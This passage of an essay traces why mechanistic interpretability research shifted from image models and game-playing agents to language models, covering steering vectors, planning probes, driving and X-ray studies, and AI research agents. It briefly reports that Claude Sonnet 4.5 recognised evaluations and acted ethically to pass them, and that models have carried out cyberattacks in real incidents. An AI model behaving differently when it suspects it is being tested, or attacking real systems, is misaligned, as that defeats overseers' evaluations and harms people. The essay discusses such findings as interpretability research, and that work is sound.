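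The same commenter suspected that the familiarity of language misleads researchers. They usually start from a concept that already has a name, such as the indirect object of a sentence, and look for the circuit that handles it. But a network might also rely on a useful category that has no name, which the commenter called a "frobnoloid". A search that starts from known concepts will miss it, and people who rate features will probably mark it as uninterpretable. The shortage of names is obvious with pictures, so researchers have to face the problem. Joseph agreed, adding that by the time people describe the world in words, they have already divided it into convenient pieces.

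Readable text makes it quicker to form hypotheses and write controlled pairs, but it doesn't ensure that the hypotheses are right. Researchers could test whether they are by running Colin's experiment on a language model, asking people to mark the words in a new passage where a feature will be active. None of these human studies includes a language model, so their evidence that image features are hard for people to understand doesn't show that text features are easier.

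Difficulty also doesn't explain the pattern of neglect well. Agents were the clearest gap even though small games are easy to control, while image models drew about as much workshop research as their share of Nanda's list would predict, even though photographs are hard to control. A reputation for difficulty may have mattered more, since someone choosing a first project in January 2023 could read Nanda's warning about reinforcement learning, but the Sokoban results weren't yet available.

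## Why did researchers and laboratories choose language models?

Researchers had reasons to prefer language models that were unrelated to how hard each kind of network is to interpret. Nanda argued in the 2022 list that language models matter more to the future of AI. The people who led the early image work may also have moved to laboratories that build language models, with newcomers and money following them. Language researchers had newer tools, and fashion and career rewards may have played a part. These explanations could all be true, but they lead to different expectations about when the shift happened and which image and agent problems people would still work on.

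### Relevance to advanced AI

In the image post of *200 COP in MI*, Nanda wrote that he wanted researchers to become good enough at interpretability to understand a human-level AI system one day, and to use that understanding to help align it, or make it pursue the aims its developers intend. He thought language models were far more likely than image models to be a core part of transformative AI, or AI that profoundly changes society. He expected such systems to handle images too, but still guessed that extra effort should go to language models, other things being equal.

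The argument also requires that findings about image models carry over only partly to language models, since otherwise it would hardly matter which network a researcher studied. Nanda thought that some insights transfer but listed several differences. InceptionV1 takes in continuous pixel values instead of discrete words and classifies pictures instead of generating anything. It also has no attention heads and no residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output.

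The phrase "other things being equal" matters because an image project might produce more findings than a language project. If a finding about an image model were worth 30% as much, for Nanda's purpose, as an equally good finding about a language model, an image project would be the better choice only if it produced more than about 3.3 times as many findings (1/0.3). That is unlikely while few people study either kind of network, but it becomes more plausible once hundreds of people have taken the easiest language projects.

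At least one researcher, Nanda, thought that work on language-model circuits had become crowded by about the start of 2024. *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a set of slides whose timeline of the field ends in January of that year, rates this work 2 out of 10 for how much easy work is left and comments that "far too many people" are doing it. The slides also list what sparse autoencoders recover from data other than text as an easy open question. This is one person's opinion, but it should have sent some people back to image models if they were following Nanda's reasoning closely.

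Nanda also wanted the field's research to be varied, but his advice to individuals could work against that. If 100 researchers accept his guess and choose their projects separately, all 100 will study language models, even if each of them wants ten people to work on images. The field gets a mixture only if somebody coordinates it, people notice crowding, or their tastes differ. Nanda relied mostly on differences in taste, telling readers drawn to image circuits to follow their curiosity. He also called speculation about which architectures will matter "very suspect".

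The same reasoning favours agents more than image models, because Nanda thought advanced AI would probably involve reinforcement learning. His predictions about language models and reinforcement learning have both held up well, but developers now combine the two, using reinforcement learning to train language models that work as agents. In 2022, a researcher who wanted to study goals or planning had good reason to start with an agent that played a game. A few years later, the same researcher could look for them in a language model that people use for work, so the case for studying small game-playing agents weakened even as reinforcement learning became more important.

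### Where the people went

The leaders of the field turned to language models before Nanda wrote his list and before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah joined OpenAI in 2018, and Cammarata was driving the work on image circuits by 2019. The Circuits articles ended in April 2021. Olah joined Anthropic that year, and the company published its first article on transformer circuits in December.

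Few of the same people appear on both sides of this change. The slides name six main contributors to the image work besides Olah, and three to the early transformer work: Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and Nanda himself. No name is on both lists. The lists are short, and at least one of the six, Shan Carter, later worked on language models at Anthropic. Still, it is more accurate to say that the image team dispersed, and that Olah built the language work with mostly new people, than that a whole team moved from one subject to the other. (The slides give Olsson's first name as Christine.)

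Cammarata also turned to language models, but without going to Anthropic. Cammarata started a project at OpenAI to generate explanations of language-model neurons automatically, and its results were published in 2023. So Anthropic's hiring can't explain the whole change. Both companies were building large language models by then, and their interpretability researchers studied what the companies built.

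Almost all the other researchers joined later, when the field's best-known researchers were already publishing about transformers, so most of them did not switch from image models. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Newcomers learn from recent papers and look for supervisors who can help them, so a few decisions in 2021 could have had a large effect.

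Laboratories also influence what people who want to work for them choose to study. Anthropic's *Research* page describes its interpretability team as studying "how large language models work internally". Someone who wants to join that team has a reason to choose a language-model project, however important they think image models are.

### Training programmes and funding

Training programmes reinforced this preference but also produced several of the exceptions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) illustrates good research with four projects from MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. All four concern language models. But the MATS community also helped to develop Joseph and Nanda's 2024 work on image models. Bloom's decision-transformer study and the discovery of the maze agent's "up" and "right" channels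 both began at ARENA, another training programme.

These examples suggest that participants could choose an unusual subject. They don't show how often programmes rejected such proposals, or how many people never made one because no available mentor worked on agents.

There is less evidence about funding. In the image post, Nanda recommends a request for proposals by Olah, which he thought explained the open questions far better than he could. He evidently considered the request relevant to image models as well as language models. At least one funder was later interested in how narrow the field was. More than 20 researchers wrote the 2025 review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. The review notes that most work has concerned just three families of models, and it lists studying a broader range among the field's open problems.

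However, a recommendation in a review does not show which research was funded. To test whether funding drew researchers away from image models and agents, someone would need to sort several years of grants by the kind of network studied and compare them with the rejected applications.

### Tools and places to publish

In December 2022, image researchers had useful tools for looking at networks. The website OpenAI Microscope showed a feature visualisation for every neuron in a range of image models. Another website, the Weight Explorer, showed how InceptionV1's neurons connect, though Nanda called it "somewhat janky". But testing an explanation by activation patching also requires software that can change activations while the network runs.

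Much of the older software was also out of date. Lucid, the OpenAI team's library for feature visualisation, used the first version of the programming framework TensorFlow, which Google had replaced with a second version in 2019. Nanda told readers not to bother learning it and pointed them to Lucent, a version of Lucid for the newer framework PyTorch.

Nanda had written TransformerLens, a library for language models. It provides hooks, which are points in a network where a researcher's code can read or replace an activation. With these, a researcher can do activation patching by attaching a short function to one hook. The library converts many models to one format, so researchers can often repeat an experiment on another model by changing only the model's name. Nanda used the same code to look for one kind of attention head in 40 models.

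He thought others could extend these hooks to image models, especially vision transformers, with some work. Two comments under the image post suggest what newcomers faced. One reader offered a vision-transformer project that was still "kind of messy". Another asked what images to use for training very small image transformers, because the usual pictures of cats and dogs might be too complex. By contrast, somebody starting with a small language model could load it and type a sentence.

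The gap widened when sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 language models, which meant that researchers studying those models did not have to train their own. Those who wanted to train SAEs could use SAELens, a library that Bloom developed after the decision-transformer study. In contrast, Gorton had to train new SAEs to study InceptionV1.

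The places to publish also changed. *Mechanistic Interpretability* dates the indefinite hiatus of Distill, the online journal that had published the Circuits articles, to 2021. Anthropic's team began publishing on its own site the same year. Distill had specialised in interactive articles with many pictures, which suited image models. Its hiatus made image work less visible, although researchers could still publish at conferences and on forums. The hiatus was also partly a result of the shift to language models, since Olah had co-founded the journal.

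### Prisma and the 2024 open problems

Sonia Joseph's library Prisma was an attempt to close the gap in tools. Its description, *Prisma*, says that research on anything other than language lags behind in concepts, papers and community. The library's stated aims were to make this research "easy and fun" and to build an open-source community around it. Prisma adopted the design of TransformerLens and at first supported standard vision transformers and CLIP.

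Joseph and Nanda presented the library in March 2024 with tutorials and a new list of open problems, about 15 months after the first posts of the 2022 list. The work came from the MATS community and Blake Richards's laboratory at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Later versions of the library could also train sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In a late 2024 post, *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, Joseph wrote that the longer-term purpose was to find circuits of SAE features in models that process images.

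Joseph and Nanda argued that the most advanced models already handle images as well as text, so interpretability researchers can't study language alone. One reader was not convinced, and compared this to saying that because many countries will eventually need fusion power plants, researchers can't study only how to build them in the United States. If the main difficulty is getting fusion to work at all, studying one country is enough for now. By the same reasoning, interpretability researchers could develop their methods on language models and check later that they also work on images.

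This is a good objection to the claim that researchers need to study image models now because future AI will use images. It is weaker if images create obstacles that nobody would discover by studying text. One possible example is the difficulty of altering pictures for patching, which Rudman stresses. But that difficulty affects how quickly people can work on image models, and solving it may not help anyone understand a language model. The stronger case for Prisma is that it made image models easier to study, so people could try it without believing that images were especially important.

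Prisma also did not cover most of the networks in Nanda's two sections. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so a library for transformers was little help with the eight problems about it. The maze and Sokoban agents are convolutional too, and the researchers studying them had to write much of their own software.

### Fashion and career rewards

People may also choose a subject because others have chosen it. This effect is hard to separate from that of relevance, since a researcher who copies a well-informed colleague will often make the same choice as one who thinks the question through. Showing that fashion played a part therefore requires a case where interest grew faster than the evidence.

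The enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may be such a case. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* comes from the Google DeepMind team, which spent much of 2024 on SAEs. For months the team judged its progress by how accurately and sparsely an SAE reproduced a model's activations. When it later tried SAEs on practical tasks, the results were often poor. For example, the team had predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. It concluded that SAEs were useful for discovering unexpected things, but not useful enough to justify how much the field had invested in them. It also admitted to a bias, common among interpretability researchers, towards methods that seem exciting or fancy.

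This shows that a method can attract more attention than its results justify, but not that people chose language models over image models for the same reason. If anything, the popularity of SAEs helped image research, since several of the best studies of InceptionV1 and vision transformers use them.

Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe argue in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that the word "mechanistic" describes a cultural movement as well as a kind of method. In their account, the movement formed alongside an older community that studied the interpretability of language technology, and many members of that community later adopted the label. If they are right, many language researchers could join the field by describing their existing work in new terms, and some of the apparent growth in mechanistic work on language would be a change of name.

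Computer-vision researchers had also long worked on explaining image models, but in a separate community. Joseph wrote about the gap between people who build vision-language models and people who do mechanistic interpretability. Joseph also asked how far the newer field is rediscovering older work on causal inference and on disentanglement, the attempt to make a network represent each property of its input separately. Joseph answered that the older researchers were less interested in controlling or auditing models, so their conclusions may differ.

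Nanda's posts on image models and reinforcement learning received a respectable number of forum votes, which suggests that fashion alone doesn't explain the choice of language models. Career rewards are a more plausible explanation, given how laboratories describe their teams, but nobody in these accounts reports giving up an image or agent project to improve their chances of getting a job.

### What the laboratories want now

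In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends working on problems that matter for making advanced AI safe, and measuring progress on "proxy tasks", practical tests that researchers can run on today's models. The team wanted its work to produce useful results within about ten years, and gave extra weight to work that could do so within two to five.

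Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model recognised the tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the vector from one pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The researchers therefore fixed an important test with a simple intervention and little understanding of the underlying mechanism. Nobody could have done this work on InceptionV1, because an image classifier can't recognise that it is being tested.

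The team advises people doing exploratory research to begin in a "robustly useful setting", one that resembles future AI systems in important ways. The team excludes toy models and even GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 124 million parameters, because findings about them may not apply to frontier models. The maze agent is far smaller than GPT-2 Small and does not process text. The team accepts that projects on small models can be excellent but holds them to a higher standard, requiring a convincing reason why the result would matter and a practical test of it.

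Some of the 2022 problems could meet the second requirement. Problem 8.7, for example, calls for a falsifiable prediction about the CoinRun agent, which is the kind of test that *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* praises. It would be harder to show that success on a small platform game improves researchers' chances of predicting the goals of a large language model.

Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to focus on a long-term attempt to understand networks fully, and now gives more attention to work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that developers may become less able to supervise models by reading their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the steps down.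 Another reason is that models have misbehaved in incidents that include cyberattacks on real people and systems, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

Both reasons apply to language models in use. The team will continue some basic science on how models think and how training generalises, so work without an immediate application is still possible. But research on an image classifier or a Sokoban agent would have to compete with questions about Claude for that smaller share of the team's work.

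Nanda and Lindsey both helped write the 2025 review that called for a broader range of models. A question can be worth answering even if it isn't the best use of a particular team's time, but laboratories are unlikely to answer such questions. Laboratories are only part of the field, however. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that pragmatic interpretability has the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers, while Wiblin speaks of hundreds in mechanistic interpretability as a whole.

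Some researchers object to the new standard itself. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability methods take more effort than reading a model's output but have to compete with that approach on the same tasks. As a result, the work that survives will be whatever improves the score, even if it explains little. On this view, the policy would also discourage complete explanations of language models. That seems right, since the DeepMind team's doubts about toy models apply equally to the toy language models and algorithmic tasks elsewhere in the 2022 list.

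### A return to image models

Not everyone has accepted these priorities. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, returned to InceptionV1 in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the early evidence for superposition. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah had found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if stored there to be recovered later. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it.

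The essay instead attributes InceptionV1's confusing late layers to weak tools and faults in the network's design. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. In a version that Cammarata trained on the same data and at the same size, but with later architectural improvements, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly understandable, and the smaller networks used coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

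Cammarata then applied the idea to language models. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90% of what the essay calls neuron poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of language-model neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models and tools. Cammarata acknowledges that the newer one depends on what counts as a single function, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Any general claim that single neurons are enough must also explain Gorton's results in InceptionV1's early layers, where combinations of neurons detect curves that no single neuron covers.

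If the hypothesis is even partly right, it is a good example of the transfer that Nanda hoped for, because studying an image classifier will have led to a better way of studying language models. Investors and laboratories have taken an interest in the work. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026) reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. So research on image models can still attract money, at least when it seems likely to help explain language models.

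### Which explanations fit the timing and the exceptions?

The timing best fits the relevance argument and the movement of people. GPT-3, which convinced many researchers that language models would keep improving, came out in 2020, and Olah changed subject in 2021. These two explanations are hard to separate, since Olah presumably moved partly because of what Anthropic planned to build. Personal ties may also have mattered, since Olah had written a paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in 2016.

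Tools can't have started the shift to language models, because Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic, when the language work was already under way. They probably helped to prolong it. But poor tools don't seem to have been the main obstacle to other research, since two of the most important image papers, on CLIP's attention heads and on registers, date from 2023, before Prisma. Turner's team also had its first steering vector for the maze agent working within weeks, without a standard library. The laboratories' recent priorities came too late to explain why researchers passed over these problems in 2023 and 2024.

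The relevance argument persuades only people whose main aim is to make advanced AI safe. This explains why much of the later work on image models came from researchers at universities and Meta who wanted to improve those models or learn how vision works. Even *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that its advice about choosing problems is less relevant to someone who simply wants to understand networks.

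The most thorough studies of agents also fit this explanation, because they concern goals and planning, which people worried about advanced AI have particular reason to understand. Interpreting an ordinary Atari or OpenAI Gym agent received much less attention. Nanda's own enthusiasm predicted progress less well. The planning problem, 8.14, now has the most complete answer, although it is one of the four he didn't star.

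Nanda thought reinforcement learning would probably be part of advanced AI, and thought language models far likelier than image models to be at its core. If relevance to advanced AI were the only reason for researchers' choices, agents should have drawn more follow-up than image models, but the workshop programmes suggest they drew less. The supply of people and tools explains the difference better. Image models had a large research community of their own, and vision transformers are similar enough to language models for researchers to reuse their methods. Small agents lacked both advantages. Their designs range from the maze agent's plain convolutional layers to the Sokoban agent's recurrent memory, and each new study needed both a trained agent and software to examine it. By the time better tools might have arrived, researchers could use language models to study what reinforcement learning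 does to a network.

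## What knowledge was lost, and what carried over?

The early papers on image models and agents still exist, and so do many of the networks. If the field lost any knowledge by moving to language models, it was mostly knowledge that researchers would have gained had they kept working on image models and agents. Estimating that loss means guessing what they would have found.

People who think little was lost can point out that methods move easily from one kind of network to another. For example, language-model researchers popularized sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and others then used them on InceptionV1. On this view, the knowledge that doesn't carry over is mostly detail about networks that hardly anyone depends on, such as why a simulated mouse prefers one corner of a maze.

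Others can argue that the field gave up good test cases, because in a maze or a Sokoban level a researcher can work out the right answer and check whether a method finds it. For example, Taufeeque and colleagues had already identified the channels that hold an agent's plan, so they had good reason to think that probes rely partly on channels that only correlate with the plan. The field also paid little attention to the image networks in cars and hospitals, and understanding a chatbot may not help much with those.

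### From the cheese vector to language models

The history of steering vectors is the best evidence that findings transfer. In January 2023, after seeing the cheese vector work in a few mazes, Turner gave a 60% chance that similar arithmetic could quickly change a language model's values without retraining. Later that year, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) reported that such arithmetic could change the topic and tone of a language model's writing.

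Their method starts with two prompts that differ in one property, such as "Love" and "Hate". The researcher runs the model on each prompt, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one set from the other. While the model processes a user's prompt, the researcher adds the difference to that layer's activations:

h′ = h + c · (h₊ − h₋)

Here h₊ and h₋ are the activations for the two prompts, h is the activations for the user's prompt, and c sets the strength. The cheese vector used the same formula, with mazes instead of prompts. Adding the "Love" vector changed a model's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love.

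Adding a "weddings" vector to GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%. The vector also improved the model's predictions of text about weddings and hardly affected its predictions of other text. The effects on toxicity were smaller. In a 2024 revision of the paper, steering lowered OPT's toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but made the model's writing less fluent. Llama 3's score fell only from 0.114 to 0.108.

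The maze project probably brought the discovery of the steering method forward, but language-model researchers might have found it anyway, since others were already close. Turner and colleagues mention earlier image generators in which adding a vector could produce a smile, and a 2022 study that found steering vectors for language models by a slower search. Another team independently developed a similar method for making models more truthful.

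*Does Steering Break Your Model* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 steering methods with two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Each method had to make a model express a given concept in its answers. An AI judge scored the result from 0 to 2, and other tests measured damage to fluency, mathematics and safety, among other things. No steering method beat a well-written prompt at expressing the concepts without also doing more damage overall.

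The table gives results for the smaller model. DiffMean is the most similar method to the cheese vector, since it adds the difference between average activations with and without the concept. A-PSR learns its vectors through training and adjusts their strength from token to token. The first three columns of numbers show changes on the judge's scale for English prompts. The last column shows the overall improvement in four other languages as a share of the improvement in English.

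| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Improvement kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |

The simple version of steering that came from the maze is therefore a poor way to control a language model when a prompt would work. But the comparison favours prompting, because a user can ask for most of these concepts. Steering is more useful when asking may not work. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, the model might not have believed an instruction saying it was not being tested.

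Steering vectors are also unreliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, which found that vectors had the opposite of the intended effect on a significant share of inputs in two chat models. Some behaviours were also much easier to steer than others, and these were largely the same in both models. A partial cause of the unreliability, according to the 2026 paper, is that models favour certain answers, such as "A" over "B", whatever the question.

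Such problems had already appeared with the cheese vector, which worked only when subtracted, and only for cheese in nearly the same place. But researchers could check what it did by removing the cheese from the maze and comparing the mouse's behaviour. The method carried over to language models, but this check mostly did not, because there is no equally simple comparison for a vector that is supposed to represent honesty.

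### Maps and plans in a language model

Researchers also took questions about agents' goals and plans to language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave text mazes to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, with one token for each square. The model could see the whole maze and chose one move at a time. A standard search program calculated the best moves, so the researchers had one of the main advantages of small games even though the network was large.

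The model's behaviour partly resembled goal misgeneralisation. When a door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key. But when two equally short paths led to the goal and one of them contained a useless key, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this competed with the goal in the prompt.

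To find out whether the model had an internal map, researchers trained probes to predict whether each square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. A small neural network was right about 70% of the time, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded maps often showed the goal on several neighbouring squares and missed many walls, but the single best guess for the position of the goal or the agent was less than two steps off on average.

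On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the decoded maze. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open area, so many of the wrong moves would be right by chance even on a badly wrong map.

The researchers also tried to decode the model's next ten moves, before and after it wrote out its reasoning. They decoded all ten at once so that the decoder couldn't guess later moves from earlier ones. Their best decoder predicted the next move 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. But it was better at getting all of the first five moves right before the reasoning, at 7.3%, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The map also became harder to read after the reasoning, with accuracy falling from 75% to 60%. The model may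 represent a rough plan at first, then mainly its next move.

None of this establishes that the model uses the map or the plan. Patching a single layer at the tokens where researchers had found the map with probes did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers patched every layer at once, either at the maze tokens or just before the answer. By contrast, editing one layer usually rerouted the Sokoban agent. So researchers have better evidence of planning in a small network that few people use than in a language model solving a simpler puzzle.

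### The missing replications

The findings about small agents should hold in other games and network designs if they are to tell us anything about agents in general, but few people have checked whether they do.

| Finding | Same design, other training runs | Other designs or games |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese vector in the maze agent | Worked in other maze networks that sought cheese | Similar vectors much weaker in a smaller network for Heist |
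| Planned routes in Sokoban | Same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks | Preliminary signs in a ResNet, weaker results in Pac-Man |
| Look-ahead in Leela | No known test | No known test |
| Spatial gating in Heist | No known test | No known test |

The maze and Heist agents differ in both game and network size, and two more training runs would help show which difference matters. A researcher could train the maze agent's 15-layer network on Heist and the Heist agent's five-layer network on the maze. If the five-layer network also responded poorly to a cheese vector, its size would be the likely cause.

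In the Heist study, the student's probes identified the agent's next target with 99.3% accuracy in the third convolutional layer, but only 76.8% near the output. They identified its direction of movement best near the output, with 67.3% accuracy. It would be easy to check whether other agents also settle on a target first and a direction later. If they do, researchers would know roughly where to look for a goal in a new network.

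For image models, the larger question is whether different networks learn the same circuits, an idea called universality. The best example is still the curve detector, which depends on line detectors in both InceptionV1 and a vision transformer. But this is only one early circuit, and ordinary photographs are full of lines and curves, so both networks might learn it even if they share few others.

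Two networks might compute the same feature differently, so a proper test would match features across several networks and then compare which earlier features each one depends on. The methods for vision transformers already list these dependencies, so the main obstacle is the work of running the comparison.

Planning circuits may not be universal, even if image circuits are. The Sokoban network's kernels rely on a memory laid out like the board, whereas GPT-OSS-20B receives a maze as a line of tokens, in which a square and the one below it may be 15 positions apart. GPT-OSS-20B would therefore need different circuits to extend a route, even if the general method were the same.

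### Cars and X-rays

Some companies already use networks that turn camera images directly into driving decisions. Motzkus, of the car-technology company AUMOVIO, and Bernhard examined two research models of this kind in *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026). Each model proposes many paths and scores them, and the researchers trained SAEs on the layer just before the scoring.

In one model, features for a car directly ahead affected every score, including the one for obeying traffic lights. The model had apparently learned to treat a stationary car as a sign of a red light, because the two often occur together. This could be dangerous at a junction where no other car is waiting. The CoinRun agent made the same kind of mistake.

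The other model did not seem to use its rear camera. Removing the camera's image did not change the SAE features, and the researchers found no measurable effect of the camera on the model's output. An engineer who looked only at driving scores could easily miss this. Motzkus and Bernhard also report that switching off features linked to errors, without retraining, improved the scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights.

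For *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built their own driving model and trained it on Waymo's public data. Groups of SAE features predicted with 98.3% accuracy whether the car was meant to go left, right or straight. This main result is weaker than it sounds because the model receives that instruction as an input. The picture alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, the instruction for 26.1% and the car's recent movement for 24.0%. Another 18.5% came from the picture in combination with the other two.

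In a better test, the researchers edited pictures to turn green lights red or add stop signs and pedestrians, and recorded which features changed. They then raised each of those features directly to see whether the car would brake. The two effects had the expected relationship in 61% of cases, when chance would give about 50%. The correlation was only 0.172, so one measurement explains about 3% of the variation in the other. The features respond to what is on the road, but for most of them, that response is a poor predictor of how they affect braking. The tests also compared planned paths with recordings, so the model's driving never affected what happened next.

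The two driving papers appeared three months apart, and each describes its approach as the first of its kind. This suggests there was little earlier work to build on.

Medical imaging has had a similar start. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, trained SAEs on MedCLIP, a version of CLIP for chest X-rays and their reports, and found the SAEs' features easier to interpret than MedCLIP's own. Another AI model named the features, so a radiologist might not agree with every label. Bouzid and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, studied MAIRA-2, which writes reports about X-rays. They found features for pacemakers, tubes, enlarged hearts and fluid around the lungs, but steering with them had "mixed success". *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) reports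 that models trained on medical images without labels have features that match parts of the body.

The five studies all examine research models, so they aren't evidence of how the networks in today's cars and hospitals work. Companies may have analysed their own products without publishing the results. All five use SAEs, which fits the view that tools developed mainly on language models can be applied to images again when researchers want them. The studies date from July 2025 or later, two and a half years after Nanda's list. Earlier work might have found faults like the unused camera and the traffic-light shortcut.

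### Could AI agents do the neglected work?

If AI agents can do this kind of research, a shortage of interested people matters less. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery*, tested whether they can, using the Sokoban planning study by Bush and colleagues. In their system, Station, six AI agents choose their own research directions, run experiments, and write papers for one another to read. Three used Gemini 3.1 Pro, two used Claude Opus 4.8 and one used GPT-5.5.

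The agents had to find out whether a trained Sokoban network plans. They had no access to the internet or the original paper. One agent supervised the others and made them stay with a research direction for at least 60 of the 300 rounds. The agents also had to stop every 50 rounds and assess their work as an outside expert would. Before the runs, the researchers divided the original paper's results into 11 findings. A finding counted only if the agents' final report stated it and gave evidence for it.

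| Type of finding | What the report had to establish | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Probing (4) | The network's memory holds predictions several steps ahead, which a probe can read square by square | 99.1% |
| Planning (4) | Plans improve with computation, change when a route is bad, grow from both boxes and targets, and develop in parallel | 63.9% |
| Intervention (3) | Edits based on a probe's weights change the plan and can send the agent along a longer route | 60.5% |

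Station's agents recovered 8.33 of the 11 findings on average, or 75.8%. Two other AI research systems recovered between 6% and 19%. Without the supervisor and the self-assessments, Station's share fell to 57.9%, mostly because the agents kept probing instead of moving on to interventions. They missed one of the paper's deeper results, that plans grow from both ends.

Each run took about 44 hours of experiments on average and between 7.5 and 9.0 million tokens of output. Du and Chung give no cost in dollars, but at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, the output would cost roughly $190 to $225. The full bill would be higher, since the agents also read a lot of text and need computers for their experiments. Even so, that is very little compared with paying a researcher for months of work. A run of only 100 rounds recovered almost as much, at 72.4%.

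The scoring seems sound. GPT-5.5 did most of it, and an author of the original paper agreed with 64 of its 66 judgements without knowing which system had written each report. The original results may have been in the agents' training data, which for some of their models extends past the paper's publication in April 2025. However, prompting the models directly did not produce most of the findings. Stephen Chung is an author of both papers, so an independent repetition would be useful.

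Taking up a neglected problem would be harder than this test, for which people had already chosen a question with an interesting answer and supplied a network that contained it. When an author of the original paper rated 24 of the agents' other research proposals, 75% got only 1 or 2 points out of 5, mostly for concentrating on minor details. The agents also did worse when they had to train networks themselves, recovering 41.9% of the findings in one such task, about memory in recurrent networks.

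The agents have made some progress on problems with no known answer. In a task on vision-language models, they discovered that halving the output of the last two MLP layers while the model reads its prompt reduces mistakes about what is in a picture. This raised one model's score from 28 to 35 out of 40 test questions. The effect was real, but people still had to run the larger test that showed how much it varied. On 1,000 other questions, the same model improved only from 88.4% to 89.2%, but another improved from 58.5% to 71.2%. A human team independently reported a similar method.

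Replications would suit such agents better than open-ended research, because somebody has already chosen the question and decided what would count as an answer. A researcher could give them trained reinforcement-learning agents of several designs and ask which of the Sokoban findings hold in each. Problem 7.14, on whether curve detectors appear suddenly in training, is also well defined once somebody has retrained InceptionV1 and saved copies of it during training. Problem 8.7 would need more care, because the research agents would have to predict the CoinRun network's behavior before seeing it, and the answer has been public since 2021.
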